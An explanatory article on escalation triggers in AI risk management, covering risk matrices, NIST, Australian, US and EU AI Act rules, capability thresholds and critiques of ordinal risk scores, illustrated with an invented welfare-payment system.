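# Red-line escalation triggers in AI risk management: when a risk goes to senior review whatever its score

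## How AI risks are scored and passed up for decision

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually assess what could go wrong before a system goes live. Staff list the possible harms, rate the likelihood and severity of each, and combine the two ratings into a risk score. The project's own managers can approve a system with a low score, while one with a high score needs approval from an executive or a board. An escalation trigger, or red-line trigger, is a stated condition, such as possible physical harm, that requires the case to go to senior decision-makers whatever its score.

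Escalation here means passing a decision to someone with more authority, who may approve, change, delay or stop the system. Most escalation in AI risk management still depends on risk scores, a practice AI teams inherited from general risk management and safety engineering.

### Likelihood, severity and the matrix

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The first part, likelihood, is the chance that the harmful event happens. The second, severity, is how bad the harm would be, judged by its gravity, the number of people affected and whether anyone can put it right.

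Staff rarely have real probabilities, so they choose from a short scale of words. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) gives federal staff five levels of consequence, from insignificant to severe, and describes each level for eight kinds of risk. For discrimination, the minor level covers fairly isolated cases affecting a small number of people, while the severe level covers systemic discrimination that harms a broad part of the population. For access to public services, the levels range from brief inconvenience to widespread, irreversible loss of access. For reputation, the top level includes a minister losing confidence in the agency.

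Staff rate a particular use of AI, so the risk depends on more than how sophisticated the software is. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity that sorts risks into bands. In the version below, each scale runs from 1 to 5, and each cell holds the product of the two ratings. Scores of 1 to 5 are low, 6 to 14 medium, and 15 to 25 high.

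| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (almost certain) | 5 low | 10 medium | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |
| 4 (likely) | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 medium | 16 high | 20 high |
| 3 (possible) | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 medium | 15 high |
| 2 (unlikely) | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 medium |
| 1 (rare) | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 low |

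Ten of the 25 cells are low, nine medium and six high. The arithmetic has known faults. The most obvious is that a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) scores the same as a constant nuisance (5 × 1).

An organisation can also assign a band to each cell directly instead of multiplying. The Digital Transformation Agency did this for the five-by-five matrix in its *Threshold assessment*, which contains the pilot version of the Australian tool. Six cells have a higher band than the products above would give, and none has a lower one. For example, "unlikely" with "severe" is high in the Australian grid, where 2 × 5 = 10 would be only medium.

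Safety engineers used such grids long before AI teams did. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes matrices with three to eight bands on each axis, defined in words or figures, such as a likelihood of once a year on one site or a severity of a single death. In one example, from shipping, the analyst adds the two ratings. Addition suits scales on which each step stands for a tenfold increase, because adding steps is then the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. In another example, from a British defence standard, each cell has a letter from A to D that determines which level of management must approve the risk. A catastrophic accident never falls below class C, even at the likelihood labelled "incredible".

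Nuclear safety and aviation put numbers on both likelihood and severity. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommend the same for advanced AI wherever the estimates are reliable enough. In their illustration, a society might tolerate an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but refuse a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. They concede that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, seem too qualitative for this, and propose written scenarios instead. Most offices that fill in a five-by-five grid fall far short of both standards, because their 2 for likelihood is a judgement with no calculated probability behind it.

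### A benefits office with a score of 8

In an invented example, a city benefits office plans an AI system that flags welfare payments for suspension when the claimant may no longer be entitled to them. The staff worry about wrong suspensions, which leave entitled people without income. They think a serious run of these errors is unlikely, so they rate likelihood 2. They rate severity 4 because they know what a missed payment does to someone who lives on it. The score is 2 × 4 = 8, in the medium band.

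Under the office's rules, a project lead may approve a system with a low score, and a team manager may approve one with a medium score. Only systems with high scores go to the director's review board. The payment system has a medium score, so a team manager may approve it without telling the director.

The staff made no obvious mistake. The Australian pilot grid also rates the combination of "unlikely" and "major" as medium. But the result depends a good deal on the grid. If the staff had chosen "possible" instead of "unlikely", the score would have been 12, which still goes to the team manager, whereas the Australian grid would have put the risk in the high band.

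### Residual risk

A risk's score also depends on when staff assess it. Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation adds any new safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* has staff rate inherent risk first, counting only standard controls that already exist. Where staff are unsure or disagree, they must choose the higher rating. The system's overall rating is the highest it receives across eight kinds of risk, so lower ratings cannot offset a high one.

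Suppose the benefits office rated the likelihood at 2 because it was counting on a new safeguard, a telephone call to every claimant before a suspension takes effect. Without the call, staff would have rated it at 4. The inherent score, which ignores the safeguard, is then 16, which is high, and the residual score, which counts it, is 8. Whether the director sees the case depends on which score the rules use, and governments differ on this.

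Australian federal policy bases escalation on the inherent risk rating. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency with an inherently high-risk use must report it to the official accountable for AI, with the reasons, the proposed safeguards and the residual risks, and must place it under the oversight of a designated board or a senior executive. These duties apply even if safeguards bring the residual risk down to low. The Western Australian Government instead uses the residual risk, and sends a project to its AI Advisory Board if that risk is mid-range or higher. A project whose safeguards bring the residual risk down to low would therefore not go to the board on risk grounds.

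Under the Western Australian rule, a project also goes to the board, whatever its risk rating, if it has money from the state's Digital Capability Fund or costs more than $5 million in total. Governments are evidently used to sending some projects to senior review regardless of their score, at least when the cost is high.

### Who decides, and what they can order

The routing rules exist because senior managers have limited attention, and any rule that sends them more cases uses some of it. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using the matrix to set the management level for each safety issue, so that senior managers see the main risks without being overwhelmed by minor ones.

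In the Australian process, an assessing officer rates the risks. If all of them are low, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* allows that officer to recommend that an approving officer accept them and endorse the system. If any risk is medium or higher, the assessing officer must carry out a full assessment, narrow the system until the risk is low, or drop it. For an inherently medium risk, an agency need only consider whether a board or senior executive should take charge. The benefits office's rule, which lets medium cases stop at a team manager, is somewhat looser.

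Other governments assign senior responsibility differently. The UK Government's *Ethics Transparency and Accountability Risk Potential Assessment Form*, for automated decision-making, uses the risk level to determine where accountability for the project should sit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes an assistant deputy minister, or someone else the deputy head names, responsible for completing an impact assessment before the system goes into production. The result determines which further requirements apply.

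Large organisations also pass risks up in bulk. Teams keep a risk register, a running list of the risks they have identified, and leaders combine the registers to see risks across the whole enterprise. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, recommends this route for technology risks that first appear in a single system. This keeps leaders informed, but a team does not request a decision by entering a risk in its register.

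Whoever makes the decision can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) takes these four responses from NIST's framework. The benefits office could mitigate the risk by adding a second check. It could transfer part of the risk through a contract that makes the supplier pay for errors, although the claimant would still go without the money in the meantime. It could avoid the risk by abandoning the plan.

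Accepting a risk means deciding, with the authority to do so, that the system may go ahead with the residual risk as it stands. Whoever makes that decision should sign it. A risk that nobody noticed has not been accepted. The person who accepts a risk rarely bears the consequences. NIST points out that residual risk falls directly on users and affected people, and calls on providers to document it. In the benefits office, the team manager accepts risks whose consequences fall on the claimants.

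A senior reviewer has the same four responses and usually more power to impose them. The reviewer might approve the payment system as it stands, order a change, such as letting it flag payments but never suspend them, delay it for a six-month trial in which its flags have no effect, or stop it altogether. Caputo and colleagues describe a similar range for advanced AI, from content guardrails after release to a halt in development. They conclude that the developer should not deploy the system if no safeguard can bring a risk down to an acceptable level.

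### Tolerance and unacceptable risk in the NIST framework

All of this assumes that someone has decided what level of risk is acceptable. The best-known American guidance, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, leaves that decision to the organisation. NIST released the voluntary framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size or sector, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for part of that revision. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

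The framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level. Tolerance depends on the setting, the law and the organisation's priorities, and it changes over time. Where no established guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The benefits office set its own, perhaps without much thought, when it put the line between medium and high risk at a score of 15.

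NIST says an organisation should safely stop building and using an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk "until risks can be sufficiently managed". The word "until" means the stop is temporary. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: a significant harm is about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or the system carries a catastrophic risk. The passage includes no score, and the third example sets no minimum probability.

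The passage gives a working office little to act on. NIST doesn't say who must make the call and leaves "severe" and "catastrophic" undefined in it. To make the passage usable for developers of large general-purpose models, Barrett and colleagues ask them to set tolerance thresholds in advance and check them at each go/no-go decision on a major stage of development or deployment. Even so, the passage would probably not apply to the benefits office before launch, when no harm has occurred and nobody expects a catastrophe. It would apply later, once wrong suspensions had begun to do severe harm.

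A milder remark in the same chapter is closer to the office's situation. NIST suggests that a system may deserve higher initial priority if its developers trained it on large sets of sensitive or protected data, or if its outputs affect people. The payment system meets at least the second condition. But higher priority here means that whoever manages the risk attends to it sooner and more closely, and the team manager could do that without telling anyone more senior.

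An organisation with escalation triggers would put further questions to the office, whatever the score. Six conditions commonly appear on such lists, and each could send the payment system to the director:

- Possible physical harm: a claimant who loses the money for food, heating or medicine could fall ill.
- Unlawful discrimination: the system could wrongly flag disabled claimants, or one ethnic group, more often than others.
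- Misuse of sensitive data: the system could draw on health records that claimants supplied for another purpose.
- Effects on children and other vulnerable people: many of the payments may support families with children, or people who would struggle to appeal.
- Fully automated consequential decisions: the system could suspend a payment before any person has looked at the case.
- No way to stop the system or roll it back: the office might be unable to halt suspensions quickly, or to restore what claimants have lost.

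## What an escalation trigger does, and how it differs from a ban

The benefits office's payment system scored 8, so a team manager could approve it. Suppose the director now adopts one of the six conditions as an escalation trigger, so any system that can suspend a payment before a person has looked at the case goes to the director's review board. The score stays at 8, but the team manager can no longer approve the system.

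### The rule

The final level of a case is the higher of two things: the band of its score, and the minimum level set by any trigger it meets. With the bands in order from low to high, this is

final level = max(band of the score, minimum for each trigger met)

If a case meets no trigger, its final level is the band of its score. The payment system has a medium score but meets a trigger whose minimum level is high. Its final level is the higher of the two, so the board decides.

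A trigger can raise the level of review but never lower it. A system with a score of 20 goes to the board with or without one. A system that meets six triggers gets the same level of review as a system that meets one, although the board will want to know about all six.

A lower score doesn't cancel a trigger either. If the telephone call to claimants reduced the likelihood to 1, the score would be only 1 × 4 = 4, but the case would still go to the board. The office can avoid the trigger only by changing the fact it depends on. If a caseworker had to decide every suspension, the trigger would no longer apply and the score would determine the route again. That may be a real improvement, or the caseworker may confirm two hundred suspensions a day with little review.

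Different triggers can have different minimums. The office might decide that any use of health records needs review by at least a team manager, which would matter only for systems with low scores.

In the previous section's grid, six of the 25 cells lead to the board when no trigger applies. For a system that meets a trigger with a high minimum, all 25 do. If nearly every project meets such a trigger, the matrix hardly affects who decides, and the board gets nearly all of them. Before adopting a trigger, an office should therefore count how many of its existing projects would meet it.

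A trigger also works better if it is worded so that staff can check it without estimating a probability. A project lead can tell from the design whether "the system can suspend a payment before a person has seen the case" is true. "The system could cause harm" is true of almost any system, so staff would have to judge how likely the harm is, and the trigger was meant to bypass that judgement.

The final level determines who decides and does not change the estimate of the risk. The office should therefore record the level and the score separately, for example, as "score 8, medium; board decision because suspensions are automatic". If staff raised the 8 to a 15 to get the case to the board, nobody could later tell how likely they had thought the harm was.

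### Four devices that people call red lines

People use "red line" for at least four different rules. The table applies each of them to the payment system.

| Device | Effect on the payment system | Who can approve it | How it can escape the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The office may not build or use it | Nobody in the office | The office changes the system until the ban no longer covers it |
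| Minimum rating | Its rating cannot fall below high, whatever the score | Whoever approves high risks | The office changes the system until the condition no longer holds |
| Rebuttable presumption | It counts as high-risk unless someone shows in writing that it does not | Whoever approves high risks, unless the rebuttal succeeds | Someone writes down convincing reasons |
| Mandatory review | The score stays at 8, but the board must decide | The board | The office changes the system until the condition no longer holds |

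In the previous section, the British defence standard's floor of class C for catastrophic accidents is an example of a minimum rating, and Western Australia's rule for projects over $5 million is an example of a mandatory review.

A minimum rating and a mandatory review both send the payment system to the board, but a minimum rating also triggers the duties that organisations often attach to a high rating, such as outside testing, public registration or yearly reassessment. A mandatory review changes only who decides. The board may then order outside testing or conclude that the system needs none.

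The formula above covers minimum ratings and mandatory reviews. It also covers a rebuttable presumption, as long as staff remove the minimum once a rebuttal succeeds. It doesn't cover a ban, because no level of management can approve a banned system.

Staff who mistake a trigger for a ban may drop a useful project, or describe it so that it seems not to meet the condition. A director who thinks a ban is only a trigger may approve something unlawful, believing that a senior signature is enough. A trigger can also be worded more loosely than a ban. If a trigger is somewhat too broad, the board spends some hours on false alarms, whereas a ban that is too broad stops systems that nobody had reason to stop, and no one in the organisation can correct the error case by case.

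### The veto in ELECTRE

Decision analysts faced a similar problem long before AI governance. When they compare options on several criteria, they often weight each criterion and add up the weighted scores, so good results on some criteria can offset a very bad result on another. ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French operations researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, guards against this with a veto.

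In ELECTRE, an analyst concludes that option A is at least as good as option B only if two conditions hold. The criteria that favour A must together carry enough weight, and A must not be worse than B on any criterion by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

Suppose the benefits office compares the AI system with its present manual checks on cost (weight 0.3), speed (0.2), staff time (0.2) and wrong suspensions (0.3). The AI system is better on the first three, which gives it a combined weight of 0.7, above the 0.65 the office requires. But it would produce 40 wrong suspensions per thousand, against 10 for the manual checks. That difference of 30 exceeds the office's veto threshold of 25, so the analyst cannot conclude that the AI system is at least as good.

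The analyst also cannot conclude that the manual checks are at least as good, because only 0.3 of the weight favours them. Under ELECTRE the two options are therefore incomparable, and somebody has to choose between them by other means. An escalation trigger similarly blocks automatic approval without imposing a refusal.

Unlike a veto, which depends on a measured gap between two options, a trigger depends on a fact about one system, so the office could use a trigger before it had any error rates. A veto also doesn't name the person who should decide. In ELECTRE TRI, a version of ELECTRE that sorts options into ordered categories, the analyst compares each option with a profile that marks the edge of a category. Under its more cautious sorting procedure, a veto can keep an option out of a better category however well it does on everything else, which comes close to a minimum rating.

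### US memorandum M-25-21

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), better known as M-25-21, sets out a rebuttable presumption that US federal agencies work with. Vought issued it in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The document does not cover AI in national security systems, and its rules on high-impact AI do not bind the intelligence agencies.

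An agency first considers what the AI is for. M-25-21 lists fifteen groups of uses and presumes that AI in any of them is "high-impact". The uses include traffic control, medical diagnosis, parole decisions, and federal hiring and pay. One group covers decisions on whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, fraud detection, and penalties. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its payment system would fall in that group regardless of the staff's likelihood rating of 2. The list is not exhaustive, so an unlisted use can also be high-impact if it meets the definition.

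Under that definition, AI is high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, access to housing or credit, health or safety. Vought does not define "principal", though whether a system counts as high-impact can depend on that word. If caseworkers suspend nearly everyone the system flags, the flag is surely a principal basis for the suspension. An agency could argue that it is not if caseworkers open a full inquiry in which the flag has little influence. Many offices will fall between these two cases.

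Under M-25-21, an AI use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot take a use out of that category just by having a caseworker sign each suspension. It would have to show that the AI's output carries too little weight in the decision for the use to count as high-impact.

Under M-25-21, an official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. In the larger agencies, this officer holds a senior executive post or its equivalent. The official does not need the officer's approval, but the officer can reverse the conclusion at any time and must give the determination to OMB on request.

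**Minimum practices.** If the use is high-impact, the agency must follow seven practices:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor the system in use;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

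The impact assessment must include the signature of whoever accepts the risk and the findings of an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system. Agencies had a year, until early April 2026, to document that they were following the practices.

The Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, base them on an assessment of that system, tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year. The officer cannot delegate this power downwards. A small, short pilot is exempt from the practices if the officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible.

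As far as the law allows, the agency must publish a summary of every determination and waiver, with its justification. An agency with no determinations or waivers must say so publicly. Journalists and claimants' lawyers can therefore see a weak argument that a benefits system isn't high-impact, which probably does more to discourage such arguments than the notice to the Chief AI Officer.

If a high-impact use of AI does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. The agency can resume once it complies, so this isn't a ban on the use.

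M-25-21 is only partly an escalation trigger. High-impact status brings more work and an independent reviewer, but not necessarily a more senior decision-maker. Vought tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", so a team manager in a federal benefits agency could in principle accept the risk of a high-impact system. Any attempt to exempt a system from the high-impact requirements, whether by determination, waiver or pilot, must go to the Chief AI Officer. An agency that wanted its director to decide on every listed use would have to add that rule itself.

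### The EU AI Act: bans and the high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a category of high-risk systems and, in Article 5, bans certain practices outright, including social scoring and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) cannot get around Article 5 by sending the system to its board for review.

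High-risk systems are lawful if they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can enter the category. It may be a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act.

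Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement and migration, but only the uses listed within each area count. The Commission can change the list only through a formal legal procedure. Assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits is a listed use, so the payment system may fall under Annex III.

The same technology can be banned in one setting and fall under the high-risk rules in another. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and normally treats it as high-risk wherever the ban doesn't apply. An organisation therefore has to check the bans first. Data protection law or national law may still forbid a use that the Act classes as high-risk.

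Human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III. The chapter on Annex III in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. The Act instead requires high-risk systems to have human oversight.

### The four exemptions, and the rule that cancels them

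Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system does only one of four limited kinds of task. The Commission's draft gives examples of each:

- **A narrow procedural task.** A system may sort school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for, or flag incomplete forms. It may not rank documents or label them "useful" and "less useful".
- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A system may flag contradictions in a finished decision. It may not propose a substantially different one.
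- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A system may analyse completed eligibility checks for quality control, as long as it proposes no outcome in live cases and a person properly reviews anything it finds.
- **A preparatory task.** A system may give a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. It may not recommend what to do in the case.

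A system needs to meet only one of the exemptions. The provider does not also have to estimate the remaining risk, and the European Commission accepts that there may be some. Staff can therefore classify a system without ever giving it a risk score. However, the exemptions are narrow because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This condition is stricter than the American one. A flag that was one of five things a caseworker considered might not be a "principal basis" for a suspension, but it could still materially influence the decision.

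The payment system probably qualifies for none of the four, since it evaluates live cases and selects claimants for suspension. Splitting it into modules wouldn't help, because the Commission's draft treats components that together influence a decision as one system. The draft applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for one of the four exemptions, for example because its task is narrow. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting from a claimant's records whether they are still entitled to a payment very probably is.

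In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its past recruitment decisions, which could qualify for the exemption on patterns. But the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That is profiling, so the rule removes the exemption even though the people profiled are not the applicants. By contrast, a customs system that assesses the risk of consignments from data on goods, routes and payments does not profile anyone.

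A system on the Annex III list is therefore presumed to be high-risk, and this presumption can be rebutted on only four grounds. If the system profiles people, high-risk is its minimum rating, and no written argument about its task can lower it.

The provider first judges for itself whether its system is exempt. Before putting the system on the market or into service, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the exempted system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

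A high-risk classification under the Act brings legal duties, and the provider decides which of its managers will handle them. The Act does not require anyone senior in the organisation to decide whether to launch, so the benefits office could comply in full and still leave that decision to a team manager.

#### The status of the guidelines

These readings of Article 6 come from a draft that the European Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the comment deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the examples could still change.

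The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not be legally binding even in their final version, and the general-principles chapter leaves any authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it should keep a written record of its reasons.

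### The AI Act's dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also added two bans.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
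| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk systems that are products or their safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began to apply |

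The new bans have applied for only a few days. They cover realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material, with an exception for conduct that national law permits, such as criminal investigation.

These bans also depend partly on safeguards. A provider breaks them if it offers a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general image generator with good safeguards therefore remains lawful. A user breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Applying a ban can thus require judgement about safeguards, much as a risk assessment does, but regulators and courts make the final judgement, and the provider's management cannot choose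 to accept the risk.

Because of the postponement, the high-risk rules would not yet apply if the benefits office were in the EU and launched the payment system in March 2027. The system would have until August 2030 to comply, unless the office significantly changed the system's design after December 2027. For more than three years, the office's own triggers could be the main reason anyone senior looked at the system, although data protection law would apply throughout.

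In its 2026 amendment, the European Union shortened the registration form for exempted systems, but a provider that relies on Article 6(3) must still document its assessment and register the system.

### Global red lines and capability thresholds

In public debate, "red line" usually has a wider meaning. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories include more than 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, among them former heads of state and Nobel laureates. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as specific, "non-negotiable prohibitions".

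The article distinguishes between banned uses and banned behaviours. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces applies to the people who deploy the system. A ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon applies to the system's behaviour, so the developer must design the system to refuse even when a user orders it to help. The developer would also have to show before release that the system will not break this ban. The article concedes that developers probably cannot show this for many current language models, and concludes that they should then change how they build the models.

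Such bans need precise wording. The article proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It describes self-replication without human approval as fairly easy to define and "power-seeking" as hard. An organisation that uses triggers can leave more of the grey area undefined, because someone with authority will review each case that falls in it.

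Capability thresholds are closer to triggers than to bans. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and a risk threshold on the likelihood and impact of harm.

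Most developers' own frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A developer tests whether its model can, for example, give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. If it can, the framework requires a set response, such as tighter security or a pause in deployment. The threshold works like an escalation trigger in that the test result alone determines the response, without a likelihood rating.

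Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a capability test can find a source of risk but does not measure how likely or how severe the harm would be. Many thresholds also rest on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which people can apply differently. Legislators have tried to be more exact. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

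The weakness matters less for escalation than for measuring risk, because a trigger only has to pick out cases that deserve a senior decision, and a dangerous capability seems a good enough reason for one. It matters more when the threshold also determines the response, because a developer could then pause a fairly harmless model or release a dangerous one with safeguards too weak for the threat.

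Another difference is that a capability threshold applies to a model, while an organisation's trigger applies to a particular use. The developer often tests a model before anyone knows all the ways customers will use it. The benefits office assesses one use, and it knows who the claimants are and how their income will be affected. Its payment system could run on a model far below every developer's threshold, or on simple software with no dangerous capability, and still suspend a family's payments before anyone had read the file.

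## Why a numerical score can hide a serious risk

A trigger would send the benefits office's payment system to the board despite its score of 8. That is a good use of the board's time only if a system with a modest score can carry a serious risk. The usual argument that it can is about measurement, and it has three premises:

1. Ratings of likelihood and severity are ranks. They put cases in order without measuring how far apart they are.
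2. Multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order.
3. For a new use of AI, the likelihood of harm is often unknown.

If all three are true, a low score is weak evidence of a low risk, and probably too weak to determine who should decide how to handle it. This argument doesn't depend on a view about which harms are morally worst. Such a view is a separate reason for an override.

### Ranks and quantities

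*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies the distinction between ordinal and ratio scales to risk scores. An ordinal scale, such as school grades or finishing places in a race, gives only an order, so finishing first rather than second does not mean running twice as fast. Weights, distances and probabilities lie on ratio scales, where "twice as much" has a meaning. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so their product has no defined meaning. Replacing "unlikely" with 2 and "major" with 4 lets staff calculate a score of 8, but that score does not measure a quantity.

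The payment system will almost certainly send some claimants a confusing letter, which scores 5 (likelihood 5 × severity 1). In very rare cases, a claimant who loses the money for medicine might die, which also scores 5 (likelihood 1 × severity 5). Because the scores are the same, a project lead could accept either risk.

The two risks are equal only if the confusing letter's greater likelihood exactly offsets the death's greater severity. Suppose each step up the likelihood scale makes an event five times as likely, and each step up the severity scale makes the harm ten times as bad. The letter is then 5⁴ = 625 times as likely as the death, but the death is 10⁴ = 10,000 times as bad. The expected harm (probability multiplied by the size of the harm) from the death is therefore 16 times that from the letter.

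Fivefold steps are realistic. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, describe the UK's National Risk Register, in which the lowest likelihood category is below 0.2%, the highest is above 25%, and each covers chances five times greater than the one before. If severity also rises fivefold at each step, multiplying the ranks still puts some risks in the wrong order:

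| Ratings (likelihood × severity) | Score | Band | Expected harm with fivefold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 5 | 5 | low | 1 × 625 = 625 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | medium | 5 × 25 = 125 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | medium | 25 × 25 = 625 |

The rare catastrophe has five times the expected harm of the risk in the second row, yet it is placed a band lower. It has the same expected harm as the risk in the third row, which has nearly twice the score. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from medical physics, warns that products of ranks can give too much weight to middling ratings, and that they mislead most when severity is high and occurrence low, or the reverse. Adding the ratings, as in the Ministry of Defence's shipping example, would put the first two rows in the right order, because 1 + 5 is more than 2 + 3.

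### Cox's results

The best-known critique of the risk matrix, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The figure is so low partly because hazards in the same band get the same rating. Neighbouring bands also overlap in expected harm. In a two-by-two matrix that splits probability and severity at 0.5, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a hazard that scores 0.51 on both is rated high, with an expected harm of 0.26. A hazard with probability 0.49 and severity 0.99 is rated medium, although its expected harm is 0.49.

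The 10% figure somewhat overstates the matrix's weakness for escalation, because an organisation's risks are not random pairs and escalation only requires knowing which side of a line each one falls on. More troublingly, Cox also shows that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare.

Suppose, for example, that every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 is medium in the two-by-two matrix, and its expected harm is 0.09. One with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Under this assumption, the matrix ranks every medium hazard above every low one even though the low one always has the greater expected harm, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Real hazards rarely fit this assumption exactly, but many AI systems plausibly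 have the same general pattern of frequent small errors and rare grave ones.

Cox also worked out what a consistent matrix would have to look like. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the three requirements:

- Every risk in the top band must be greater than every risk in the bottom band.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from the bottom band to the top.
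- Risks of equal size should get the same band, at least at the two extremes.

Every cell in the lowest-likelihood row or the lowest-severity column must therefore be in the bottom band, and no cell in the next row or column may be in the top band. The lowest likelihood category reaches down to zero, so it always includes some risks with almost no expected harm, however severe the outcome would be.

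The benefits office's grid already meets both conditions. Redrawing it to Cox's rules would therefore leave the risk of a claimant's death in the bottom band, because a consistent matrix has to put any catastrophe that staff call "rare" there. The Australian pilot grid rates a risk that is "unlikely" and "severe" as high, which breaks the rule about the second row if its labels represent equal steps from zero. Its designers seem to have preferred caution to consistency, like engineers who rank risks by severity first.

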